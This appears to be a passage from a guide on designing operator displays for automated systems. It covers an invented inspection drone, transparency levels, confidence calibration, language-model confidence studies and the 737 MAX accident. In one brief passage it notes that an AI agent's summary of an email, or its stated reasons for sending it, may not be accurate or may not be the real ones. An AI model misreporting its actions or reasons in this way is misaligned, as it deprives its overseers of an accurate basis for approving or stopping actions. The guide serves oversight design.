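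A designer can shrink the problem by modelling one part of the system at a time, or by leaving out details that seem irrelevant, but this can hide failures. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) observes that failures are hard to anticipate because they come from unexpected interactions between a system's elements. If the designer models the runway menu and the altitude limits separately, she will not discover that one deletes the other. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model: limitations and tradeoffs* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) applies formal verification to people's use of a programmable device. Anyone who plans to do the same should expect the limitations and tradeoffs named in its subtitle.

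Learned systems are a harder case. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical values set in training, and nobody has sorted these into named modes. The designer therefore has no list of states to write down in the first step of the check.

One response is to avoid learned control where operators need to predict what the machine will do. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out that methods such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, perform well but are hard to verify and explain. Rules-based systems are transparent but rarely check whether a plan stays safe under uncertain conditions. The paper outlines Mallard, a rules-based agent meant to be transparent and to make this check.

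Mallard keeps aircraft on predefined routes, so it chooses between a limited number of lanes and levels instead of any possible path. These discrete choices are much easier to list and display than the inner workings of a neural network. Mallard searches for a plan that is safe for all aircraft, and tests each manoeuvre in a simulation with varying winds, varying pilot responses and lost communications. But a controller may not be able to follow a safe plan on a screen, so a designer who adopted Mallard would still have to check its display.

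Another response is to keep the learned part and put conventional code around it. The drone might use a neural network to find cracks while conventional code controls what the drone does when the link fails. The designer can then check that code as before.

The same arrangement suits an AI agent, which runs inside a program that starts it, stops it and grants it permissions. Suppose that program shows "PAUSED" both when the agent is waiting for the operator's approval and when it will resume by itself after ten minutes. An operator could go to lunch believing that nothing will happen without her, and the agent could resume while she is away. This is the same as the drone's HOLD problem, and the designer can find and fix it with the same check, because the program has a short list of states even though the language model doesn't. The check doesn't cover what the model will do once it resumes.

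## Specifying reports of intentions and reasons

Suppose the drone has finished the first span and should fly behind the north pier next, but it turns south instead. The operator's screen correctly shows that the drone is in inspection mode, with working sensors and power in reserve. She still doesn't know where it is going or why, so she can't tell a sensible detour from a navigation fault. She needs an intention report, and perhaps also the reason for the change and its likely result.

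### Three levels of explanation

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a widely used scheme for such reports. Researchers in this field use "transparency" to mean how far an interface shows a system's aims, reasoning and expected results. The scheme divides transparency into three levels, which the table applies to the drone's change of route, using invented messages.

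| Level | Content | The drone's message | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, aims and proposed actions | "Route change: south pier next, then north pier. Turning in 10 seconds." | Whether painters are at work on the south pier |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Gusts at north pier 11 m/s, limit 12. South pier 6 m/s." | Whether the readings fit the water and flags she can see |
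| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | "Both piers done by about 11:05, landing with 18 to 26% battery. North pier left out if gusts stay high past 10:50." | Whether the bridge's owner can wait for the north pier |

Each message gives her a different ground for objecting. She might accept the drone's reasons and still stop it because of the painters.

The levels follow the three stages of situation awareness in Mica Endsley's theory. Endsley's stages build on each other, but Chen and colleagues don't require a display to include all three levels. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. For example, a drone avoiding a cable could send "Climbing now, clear of cable in 2 seconds" and explain later. This is plausible, but Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*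 that nobody had tested it.

Chen and colleagues also don't expect trust to rise as a display shows more information. They want operators to accept sound proposals and reject unsound ones. An operator who learns that the drone chose its route using a faulty wind sensor ought to trust it less.

### What the machine knows about its operator

All three of the drone's messages are about the drone and its surroundings. An earlier scheme, which Lyons published in 2013 and Bhaskara summarises, also covers the operator. Four of its parts concern the machine: its purpose, its current task, how it reaches decisions and how it senses its environment. Under the other two, the machine should make clear who is responsible for which task and how much it is doing on its own, and report what it has detected about the operator's condition, such as fatigue or distress.

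The drone's designer can meet the requirement about responsibility with a fixed line on the screen, such as "Drone chooses route, you approve landings". Reporting the operator's condition is harder. Lyons suggests that a machine could alert a tired operator and recommend that it do more of the work, or take control if her condition threatens safety. But the drone can detect only that nobody has moved the joystick for four minutes, and an operator who is studying a crack doesn't move it either. The message should therefore state the observation, "No input for 4 minutes, holding here until you respond", rather than a diagnosis such as "operator inattentive". She can then correct a wrong guess, as the helicopter pilots could with their lighted buttons.

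### What happened when researchers showed more

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the levels on people managing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans and recommended Plan A. Participants either accepted it or chose Plan B. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. In three of the eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

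The simplest display gave only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, including the speed and capabilities of the vehicles. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure of, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The table uses the percentages in Bhaskara's review. Those for the simplest display were calculated by subtracting the gains she reports.

| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
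|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped with both kinds of plan, while statements of uncertainty helped mainly with the wrong ones. Neither response time nor workload increased. However, each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so the increase from 67 to 81 per cent means that participants rejected about 2.4 of them on average instead of 2.

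Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that additional detail can undo the benefit. In two experiments, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

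In the first experiment, participants had information only about the route they were on. Those who saw the reason alone accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. Wright and colleagues concluded that adding information to the reason had created ambiguity and encouraged complacency. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and participants seem to have had no way to check.

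People's opinions of the displays would have misled a designer. According to Bhaskara, the participants who saw only the reason gave the system the lowest ratings for trust and usability, although they were the best at resisting its mistakes.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the proposed route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. So reasons may be most useful when the operator can't see the evidence herself.

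The drone's designer also has to deal with old readings. "Gusts at north pier 11 m/s, measured 40 minutes ago" leaves the operator with the same puzzle as the fog report, but omitting the age would make the evidence look better than it is. The drone could instead give the age and say what it will do about the old reading: "Wind reading 40 minutes old. Will measure again before choosing a pier."

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and grounding. The experiment used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency. More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, and helped them understand the system's reasoning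 in both simple and complex traffic. But when the display included the reasoning, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do. The task was to understand the system, so the results don't show whether the navigators would have stopped it at the right moment.

### What the reviews conclude

Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017, including those by Mercado's and Wright's groups. Giving the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. In the only study that measured situation awareness, showing predicted outcomes improved participants' understanding, but the gain was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. Results for trust and usability were inconsistent.

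Later reviews are more favourable. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that reviews by Bhaskara's and van de Merwe's groups found transparency generally helpful. They also summarise a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which statistically combined the results of many experiments. Greater transparency had a large beneficial effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. It also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

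These averages may not apply to every kind of machine. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) considered automation in nuclear power plant control. They thought transparency could be a powerful remedy where automation acts unseen on individual components, but advised caution about extending it to automation that behaves more like an agent. By that reasoning, there is a stronger case for showing what the drone's motor controller is doing than for explaining its route planner.

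### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different displays under the same name. In the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, the step above "reasons" could be a predicted outcome, a statement of uncertainty or the age of a report. The numbering of levels also differs between papers. Chen and colleagues put a system's goals and proposed actions at level 1, whereas *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), which also uses three levels based on Endsley's theory, puts goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3. Two suppliers could therefore build different screens from a specification that requires "level 2 transparency", so the specification should include the actual messages.

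Participants also used the information for different tasks. Mercado's participants had to accept or reject a plan, so a good reason could change what they did. In the study that measured situation awareness, participants mainly watched a robot and answered questions about it, so a reason could improve their answers, but they had no plan to reject. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) notes that experts often supervise automation and step in when necessary instead of answering a series of proposals. Results from accept-or-reject experiments may therefore be weak evidence about an operator who spends most of the flight watching.

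Reading takes time, but a display can also save time by doing some of the operator's work. The navigators took longer when the display included reasoning, but the students in the 2024 experiment reached correct decisions faster with a fuller display. They were choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and the fuller display included the adjusted score for each factor, which probably spared them some arithmetic. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that indiscriminate disclosure can add to workload. Most of these experiments didn't find an increase in workload, but a student doing one task on one screen has more attention to spare than a pilot.

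### Whether explanations make people agree too easily

Critics object that a display full of reasons looks convincing, so people accept bad advice along with good. The 2024 experiment gives this some support. In it, 131 students each completed 200 missions with software that recommended the wrong vehicle a quarter of the time. The fuller display reproduced the software's mistakes. For instance, if the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from the bar graph. A student could discover this by checking the graph against the map.

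With the fuller display, students accepted more of the good advice but did not reject more of the bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree overall. They still made more correct decisions, so the tendency to agree did no net harm. That tendency would matter more in work where accepting one piece of bad advice does more harm than rejecting many pieces of good advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a fuller display became worse at rejecting bad advice.

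Other results count against the objection. Mercado's participants rejected more wrong plans when they saw reasons, and so did Wright's in the first convoy experiment. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants knew in advance how reliable the software was. A fuller display helped them reject bad advice from unreliable software but not from reliable software. People may check reasons closely only when they expect to find mistakes.

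The work needed for a check may also explain part of the difference. Mercado's participants had received messages relevant to the choice of plan, and the display showed them where the agent was unsure, whereas the students had to compare symbols and numbers across two displays. No experiment has isolated this factor, but it suggests putting each reason next to the evidence for it. If the drone gives gusts as its reason, the screen should show the sensor's health and a live view of the water beside the reading.

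Air traffic controllers checked an agent's reasons in a similar way in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). The display highlighted the aircraft the agent had treated as relevant. Controllers considered whether these were the right aircraft and whether the plan suited them. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and they based their trust on those judgements. They could make these judgements because the reasons consisted of things they would have looked at themselves.

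Researchers have tried several remedies for uncritical agreement:

- **Leaving out the recommendation.** Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students the vehicle task with and without recommendations. Without them, students were better at noticing inaccurate information on the display, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. The additional information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.
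- **Letting operators ask for reasons.** In two experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants could choose the fuller display for each mission. They chose it 41 per cent of the time, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but were no more accurate than with a fixed display. In these experiments a fixed fuller display didn't improve accuracy either, although it did when the researchers pooled the data from their work on this task.
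- **Explaining beforehand.** Pharmer and colleagues told participants, before a simulated ship-collision task, which features of the situation the software took into account. Participants then followed its advice more and performed better.

None of these remedies clearly makes people better at rejecting bad advice. A designer who can't tolerate an operator accepting bad advice needs some other protection, such as a software limit that no approval can override.

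### Choosing what to show

The evidence doesn't support a single best level, so the designer should choose the content for each decision. These rules fit the results so far:

1. Report each change of plan before carrying it out, unless the drone has to act at once to avoid a collision.
2. Give a reason when the operator has a decision to make and could know something that overturns it. The gust reading qualifies, because she can look at the water. The route planner's internal score doesn't.
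3. Give the expected outcome when the choices lead to different results, and include whatever could change it.
4. When seconds count, keep the action and its outcome on the screen and save the reason for later. The navigators' slower reading supports this, although it isn't a direct test.
5. Teach reasons that never change before the flight. The operator doesn't need a message every time the drone keeps two metres from a girder.
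6. Explain more during planning than during flight. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends volunteering more about intentions during planning and when uncertainty is high.

### Showing the plan before an action that cannot be undone

The operator can call the drone back if she dislikes a detour, but she can't recover photographs that it has deleted. The drone should show her the plan and wait for her approval before any action that can't be undone.

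Chen and colleagues describe a simple form of preview in FLEX-IT, a prototype interface for controlling unmanned vehicles. The interface draws a proposed route on the map as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. She can see at a glance what the vehicle might do and what it has permission to do.

A preview of an irreversible action needs more than a dashed line. Suppose the memory card is nearly full and the drone plans to delete the photographs of the first span. "Free up storage?" would not tell the operator that she could lose photographs. A better message is "Delete 212 photographs of span 1? 30 have no copy in the van. Nothing will be deleted unless you confirm." This states the exact effect, what would be permanently lost and what happens if she doesn't answer.

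None of the experiments above tested previews of irreversible actions, so the argument for them is only that an objection is useless once the photographs are gone. The drone should show the preview without being asked, because operators may not ask for it even when more is at stake. In Tatasciore's experiments, participants were no more likely to request the fuller display when they would lose more money for a mistake, though they only stood to lose part of a cash bonus.

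Some irreversible actions can't wait for approval, such as the drone's landing when it loses its radio link under the deck. The system must preview such an action while the operator can still prevent it, in this case before the drone flies there: "If the link fails under the deck, the drone will land in the river. Continue?"

The same rule should apply before an AI agent deletes files or sends a message. If the agent is about to email its crack report to the bridge's owner, the operator should see the recipient, the full text and the attachments. The program that runs the agent should take these directly from the unsent email, not from a summary by the language model, because the summary may be wrong and the reasons given for sending the email may not be the real ones.

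## Specifying reports of confidence

An operator who reads the agent's crack report before it goes to the bridge's owner can check the recipient, the text and the attachments, but she can't tell from these whether the four reported cracks are real. An engineer sent up a rope to inspect each one might find that two are streaks of rust. For each reported crack, she needs a confidence report that gives the probability of a definite event.

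"Crack, 80 per cent" doesn't specify which event is 80 per cent likely. It could mean that the dark line in this photograph is a crack, that girder 7 has a crack somewhere, or that the software has found every crack on the girder. The designer should word the event so that somebody could check it later, for example "an engineer who examines this line by hand will find a crack".

Forecasts also need to state the period they cover. "97 per cent chance of holding position" is reassuring if it applies to the remaining 20 minutes of the flight as a whole. If it applies to each minute separately, and the minutes are independent, the chance of holding position for all 20 is only 54 per cent.

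Designers also have to distinguish confidence from three other quantities. The drone's messages and figures in the rest of this section are invented.

| Quantity | Question it answers | The drone's message |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely is this particular output to be right? | "Line on girder 7: 80% likely to be a crack" |
| Average accuracy | How often is the system right overall? | "350 of the last 500 reported cracks were real" |
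| Urgency | How soon must the operator act? | "Tell the owner today" |
| Severity | How bad is it if the report is true? | "Girder 7 carries the main load" |

A 20 per cent chance of a crack in a main girder may deserve a closer look than a near-certain crack in a handrail. A single "alert level" that combines the likelihood of a fault with its seriousness would hide the reason for the inspection.

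### Calibration and the Brier score

Confidence reports are calibrated if the stated confidence agrees with the share of cases that turn out right. For every stated confidence *p*:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Suppose the drone reports 100 cracks, each with 90 per cent confidence, and engineers find that 70 are real. The drone is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

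If the drone had made only ten such reports and seven were real, the designer couldn't conclude much, because a perfectly calibrated system would do that badly about 7 per cent of the time.

Systems usually state many levels of confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, combine the gaps into a single figure, the expected calibration error:

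$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The formula sorts the *N* reports into *M* bins by stated confidence. For each bin *B<sub>m</sub>*, it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of reports that were right, then weights that gap by the number of reports in the bin. If the drone also made 100 reports at 60 per cent and 65 were right, that bin's gap is 5 points and the overall error is 12.5 points. The formula ignores whether confidence was too high or too low, so the designer should also record each bin's gap and its direction. These show that the drone's stated confidence is too high at 90 per cent and slightly too low at 60.

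The Brier score, which meteorologists use to judge forecasts, scores each report separately:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The stated confidence is *p<sub>i</sub>*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the crack is real and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. In the drone's 100 reports at 90 per cent, the 70 real cracks contribute 0.01 each and the 30 false ones 0.81 each, so the average is 0.25. The drone would have got the same score by stating 50 per cent every time, and 0.21 by stating 70 per cent.

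The score also rewards honest reports over exaggerated or overly cautious ones. If the true chance of a crack is *q* and the system states *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

### Telling one case from another

Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose the drone photographs 200 dark marks, of which 60 are cracks. One version of the software labels every mark "30 per cent", which is the share of all the marks that are cracks (the base rate). A second version labels 50 marks "90 per cent" and the other 150 "10 per cent". In the first group 45 marks are cracks, and in the second 15 are.

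Both versions are perfectly calibrated. But if the engineer has time to examine only 50 marks, she can expect to find 15 cracks with the first version, which gives her no reason to prefer any mark over another, and 45 with the second. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is 0.21 for the first version and 0.09 for the second.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures only this ability to tell cases apart. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real crack has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The base-rate version scores 0.5 and the other scores about 0.86.

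A designer needs both measures because the problems they detect need different fixes. If engineers count how often an overconfident system is right and find that its "90 per cent" reports are correct only 70 per cent of the time, she can relabel those reports "70 per cent". Relabelling can't make the base-rate version any better at picking out cracks, because that version gives every mark the same label.

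### Confidence in each case

An operator who knows only a system's average accuracy is in much the same position as the engineer with 200 identical labels. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether better information would help pilots. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using a neural-network decision aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft.

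Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) puts at 70 per cent in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The others saw its confidence in the current case and, according to Price, in the previous four. Pilots with this updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

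This is good evidence for reporting confidence case by case. However, the updated display gave both a current value and a history, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. The display's effect on attention is also unclear. The pilots had to watch for an equipment failure that occurred once per session, and both groups missed it every time. McGuirl and Sarter took this to mean that the display added no burden, but Price pointed out that a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

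A history of confidence reports seems most useful when successive reports concern the same thing. If the drone's confidence in its position falls from 96 to 78 per cent over four minutes, the operator can bring it out from under the deck before it gets lost. The last five crack reports have no such trend because each concerns a different mark.

### Numbers, pictures and words

Price also compared formats. In one experiment, 29 young adults had to recognise whether a display showed 25, 50 or 75 per cent, sometimes while playing a game. During the game, they took an average of 1.6 seconds for a pie chart with a number, 1.9 seconds for a happy or sad face, and about 2 seconds for either a pie chart without a number or a verbal grade with a number. These differences are too small to matter much to someone studying a crack.

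A second experiment supports the objection that operators ignore confidence reports. A hundred young adults chose prescription drug plans from tables of 15. They had 45 seconds for each choice and a recommendation from software. Some saw the software's confidence as a number, a pie chart, a verbal grade or a face, and others didn't see it at all. The format made no difference to their trust, and people who saw the confidence did no better than those who didn't. Price doubted that the people who saw it were using it.

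They may have had good reason not to, because in half of the trials the stated confidence didn't track the software's accuracy, and participants learned after each choice whether they had been right. Still, a designer shouldn't assume a confidence display helps until she has compared it with no display.

Other people pay attention to the confidence figure but use it badly. In Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), 41 students looked at a simulated radar image for one second. A bar and a number then showed an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. The figures were calibrated, so a target was present in three quarters of the trials with a figure of 75 per cent.

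With clear images, the students reported a target in about 18 of 24 trials when the aid was 75 per cent confident, 12 or 13 when it was 50 per cent confident and 8 when it was 25 per cent confident. When the aid was 75 per cent confident but there was no target, they reported one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss likened this to automation bias, in which people substitute a machine's cue for their own thinking.

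Some increase in false alarms is reasonable, since people need less evidence to report something they already know is likely. But the averages imply that the students were right in only about 70 per cent of trials at the 75 per cent level. They would have been right in 75 per cent if they had reported a target every time. At the 25 per cent level, they would also have been right in 75 per cent if they had never reported one. Roughly matching their share of "yes" answers to the percentage made them less accurate than following the aid would have.

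A designer can spare operators this conversion by attaching an action to each range of confidence. Suppose a rope inspection costs £500 and missing a crack costs £5,000 on average. An inspection is then worth its cost when the chance of a crack exceeds 500/5,000, or 10 per cent. The screen could use these grades:

| Grade | Stated confidence | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Probable crack | 70% or more | Books an engineer |
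| Possible crack | 10 to 69% | Sends the drone closer, then books an engineer unless the figure drops below 10% |
| Unlikely crack | Below 10% | Leaves it until the next inspection |

Words such as "probable" are easy to read but imprecise, so the manual should define each one and the screen should show the number beside it. Operators can also misread colours. Spain and Bliss's bar was red at 75 per cent and yellow at 25, so an operator who associates red with danger could mistake a confident report for an urgent one.

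### Uncertainty displays in automated cars

Drivers have less time to interpret a percentage than bridge inspectors do. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) used a simple symbol to show drivers in a simulator that the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before the car would hit something if nothing changed. They also trusted the automation more.

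Helldin and colleagues used seven bars instead. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes that drivers who saw the bars also took control sooner than those who didn't, but trusted the automation less. Drivers responded better in both experiments, but trust rose in one and fell in the other, so a designer shouldn't judge a confidence display by whether it raises trust.

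In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a display with finer steps. Thirty-four drivers solved visual puzzles on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. One group also saw an animated heartbeat and its rate, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The drive ended in thick fog, where the car asked the drivers to take over when it was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle.

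On average, the group with the heartbeat display came no closer than 2.8 seconds to a collision, against 1.6 seconds for the others, and swerved less sharply. Their trust fell as the fog thickened and they looked at the road more, while the other group's trust didn't change with the fog. However, the drivers with the display reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles, even in clear air, because they had to keep checking the heartbeat. Kunze and colleagues suggest less obtrusive displays that people don't have to look at directly.

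The heartbeat worked as a cue to pay attention, but it isn't a confidence report in the strict sense. A reading of 110 beats a minute doesn't give the probability of anything, so nobody could check its calibration.

The car also failed only when the heartbeat was at its fastest, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers would have coped with a failure at 50 beats a minute, when the display gave them reason to look away.

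### How robots estimate their own competence

The researchers programmed the heartbeat to follow the fog, but a robot in the field has to estimate its own chance of success.

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) derives such estimates, as several "self-confidence factors", from the parts of the robot's planning software. Many planners already use probabilities, such as the chance that a gust will push a drone off course, and these can help judge how well a plan is likely to work. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) takes the same approach.

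For the drone, the simplest version would be to simulate the task many times before take-off:

1. The planner simulates the flight along the second span 1,000 times, varying the wind and the battery's performance.
2. It counts the flights in which the drone photographs every girder and lands with at least 15 per cent battery. Suppose there are 930.
3. The screen shows "Span 2: 93% chance of a full set of photographs and 15% battery at landing".

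This estimate goes out of date if the wind picks up. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot compare its observations with its model's predictions as it works. The robot uses a fast statistical test to check whether the two differ enough to call for a new assessment. If the drone's battery was predicted to lose one percentage point a minute but lost two, the drone would run its simulations again and might report "Span 2: now 58%, was 93%". Conlon and colleagues tested their method in a simulated delivery task.

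*Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) used real data from a robot that was competent in corridors but not in laboratory rooms. When the robot couldn't judge its competence, it asked a person and updated its model with the answer. It could apply what it had learned to other corridors, so it asked fewer questions. The method depends on the person knowing the answer, and the drone's operator may not know whether the drone can fly safely behind a pier.

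These are demonstrations in a few settings. A designer who wants operators to rely on "93 per cent" should collect many such predictions and count how many of the flights succeed. She shouldn't test only in the simulator that produced the estimates, because the estimates would match the simulated flights even if the simulator were wrong about real wind.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Confidence is least reliable in untested conditions, which are often where the operator needs it most. If the drone's planner doesn't model the turbulence behind a pier, all 1,000 simulated flights leave it out. Comparing predictions with observations catches such errors only if they affect the sensor readings. If the wind sensor jams at 4 metres per second and the forecast was also 4, the comparison shows no error.

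An overall calibration figure can hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the drone makes 90 reports about dry steel at 90 per cent confidence, and 81 are right. It makes ten more about wet steel, also at 90 per cent confidence, and four are right. Overall, 85 per cent of the reports are right, only 5 points below the stated confidence, but for wet steel 40 per cent are right, which is 50 points below.

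Wrong advice may also do the most harm when conditions are unfamiliar. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those without an aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and when the icing was unfamiliar. The experiment tested wrong advice rather than wrong confidence figures, but a high confidence figure attached to wrong advice is unlikely to make pilots more careful.

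The designer should therefore measure calibration separately for each condition that might matter, such as wet steel, low sun or a new type of paint. Where she has too few cases, the screen should show a message such as "Possible crack, wet surface: confidence not tested" instead of a percentage. This is less convenient than "90%", but a percentage would imply evidence that nobody has. The system should give a separate warning when it is outside its operating envelope altogether.

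### What language models know and what people think they know

An AI agent can attach a percentage to every crack it lists. A developer can derive that percentage from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next pieces of text, if they are accessible, or ask the model to write down how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which written confidence was less accurate than the internal probabilities.

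They used the models' internal probabilities to compare the models' confidence in their answers with the confidence their explanations gave people. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model assigned to answers A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The 301 participants across their two main experiments saw the questions and the models' explanations, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

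Participants generally thought the models more accurate than they were, and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations didn't convey. Participants were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when shown only the answer and how sure the model was. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors.

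Participants were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing data and did not test a working system.

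However, better estimates didn't lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions, because most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. The drone's operator, by contrast, can check a doubtful mark by sending the drone back for another photograph.

These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about a current agent. The designer should measure both the agent's calibration and the impression its reports give, because improving one may leave the other unchanged.

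A model can also give the same wrong figure repeatedly. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that learners would succeed at individual steps. The probabilities were too high by 33 points on average, and by 47 points when the model had more context. Repeated runs agreed well with each other, but the probabilities were almost unrelated to which steps the learners got right. The model was predicting other people's success, so this isn't direct evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers. But it does show why an operator shouldn't trust a percentage more because an agent gave it twice.

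Developers can train a model for calibration by using the Brier score as a penalty. The model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and the penalty grows as the probability gets further from the outcome. As the formula above shows, the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true chance of being right. Training this way encourages calibration on the kinds of question in the training set, but doesn't guarantee it on photographs of wet steel, so the designer still has to check calibration there.

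She can do that without access to the model's internal probabilities. She gives the agent several hundred photographs that engineers have already checked and records how often it is right at each stated confidence. Ordinary software can then put the measured rate beside the agent's own figure, as in "Agent's confidence 90%. In tests, 70 of 100 such reports were right." She has to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

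## Specifying warnings of limits and requests to take over

A tested confidence figure applies only to conditions like those in the test. The same is true of everything else the drone does, so its designer has to define its operating envelope and decide how the operator will learn that the drone is near or beyond its limits.

For each condition that can stop the drone from working properly, the envelope must include a measurable quantity, a limit and the evidence for that limit. A usable entry would be "Wind up to 12 metres per second, tested in 40 flights beside steel girders" (the drone's figures in this section are invented). "Moderate wind" would be too vague. Limits can also interact, so if the drone can handle only 9 metres per second with a heavier camera, the envelope must include a separate entry for that camera.

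The way to tell the operator about a limit depends on where the drone stands in relation to it:

| Situation | Example | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is known before the flight | The drone can't measure gusts behind a girder | Manual, training and pre-flight checklist |
| The drone is approaching the limit | Wind 10 m/s and rising, limit 12 | Continuous display, then an alert while there is time to act |
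| The drone has passed the limit | Wind 13 m/s | Take-over request, and an automatic response if nobody answers |
| The drone can't detect the limit | A jammed sensor shows 4 m/s in a gale | Independent monitor, and a warning in the manual |

### Limits stated before use

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer doesn't tell pilots about a function and how it can fail. MCAS, part of the flight-control software, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack became too high during manual flight. It relied on one of two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the captain trimmed it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

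Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded in their 2019 final report that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond. They also found that a development error had kept an alert from appearing when the two sensors disagreed.

Boeing had reasoned that pilots could handle a failure without knowing about MCAS, because they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The aircraft's previous flight gives this some support, since a different crew met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and reached their destination. But the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser's movement without the other alerts that a false sensor reading sets off, such as a stall warning. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more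 than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, whereas official guidance assumed four.

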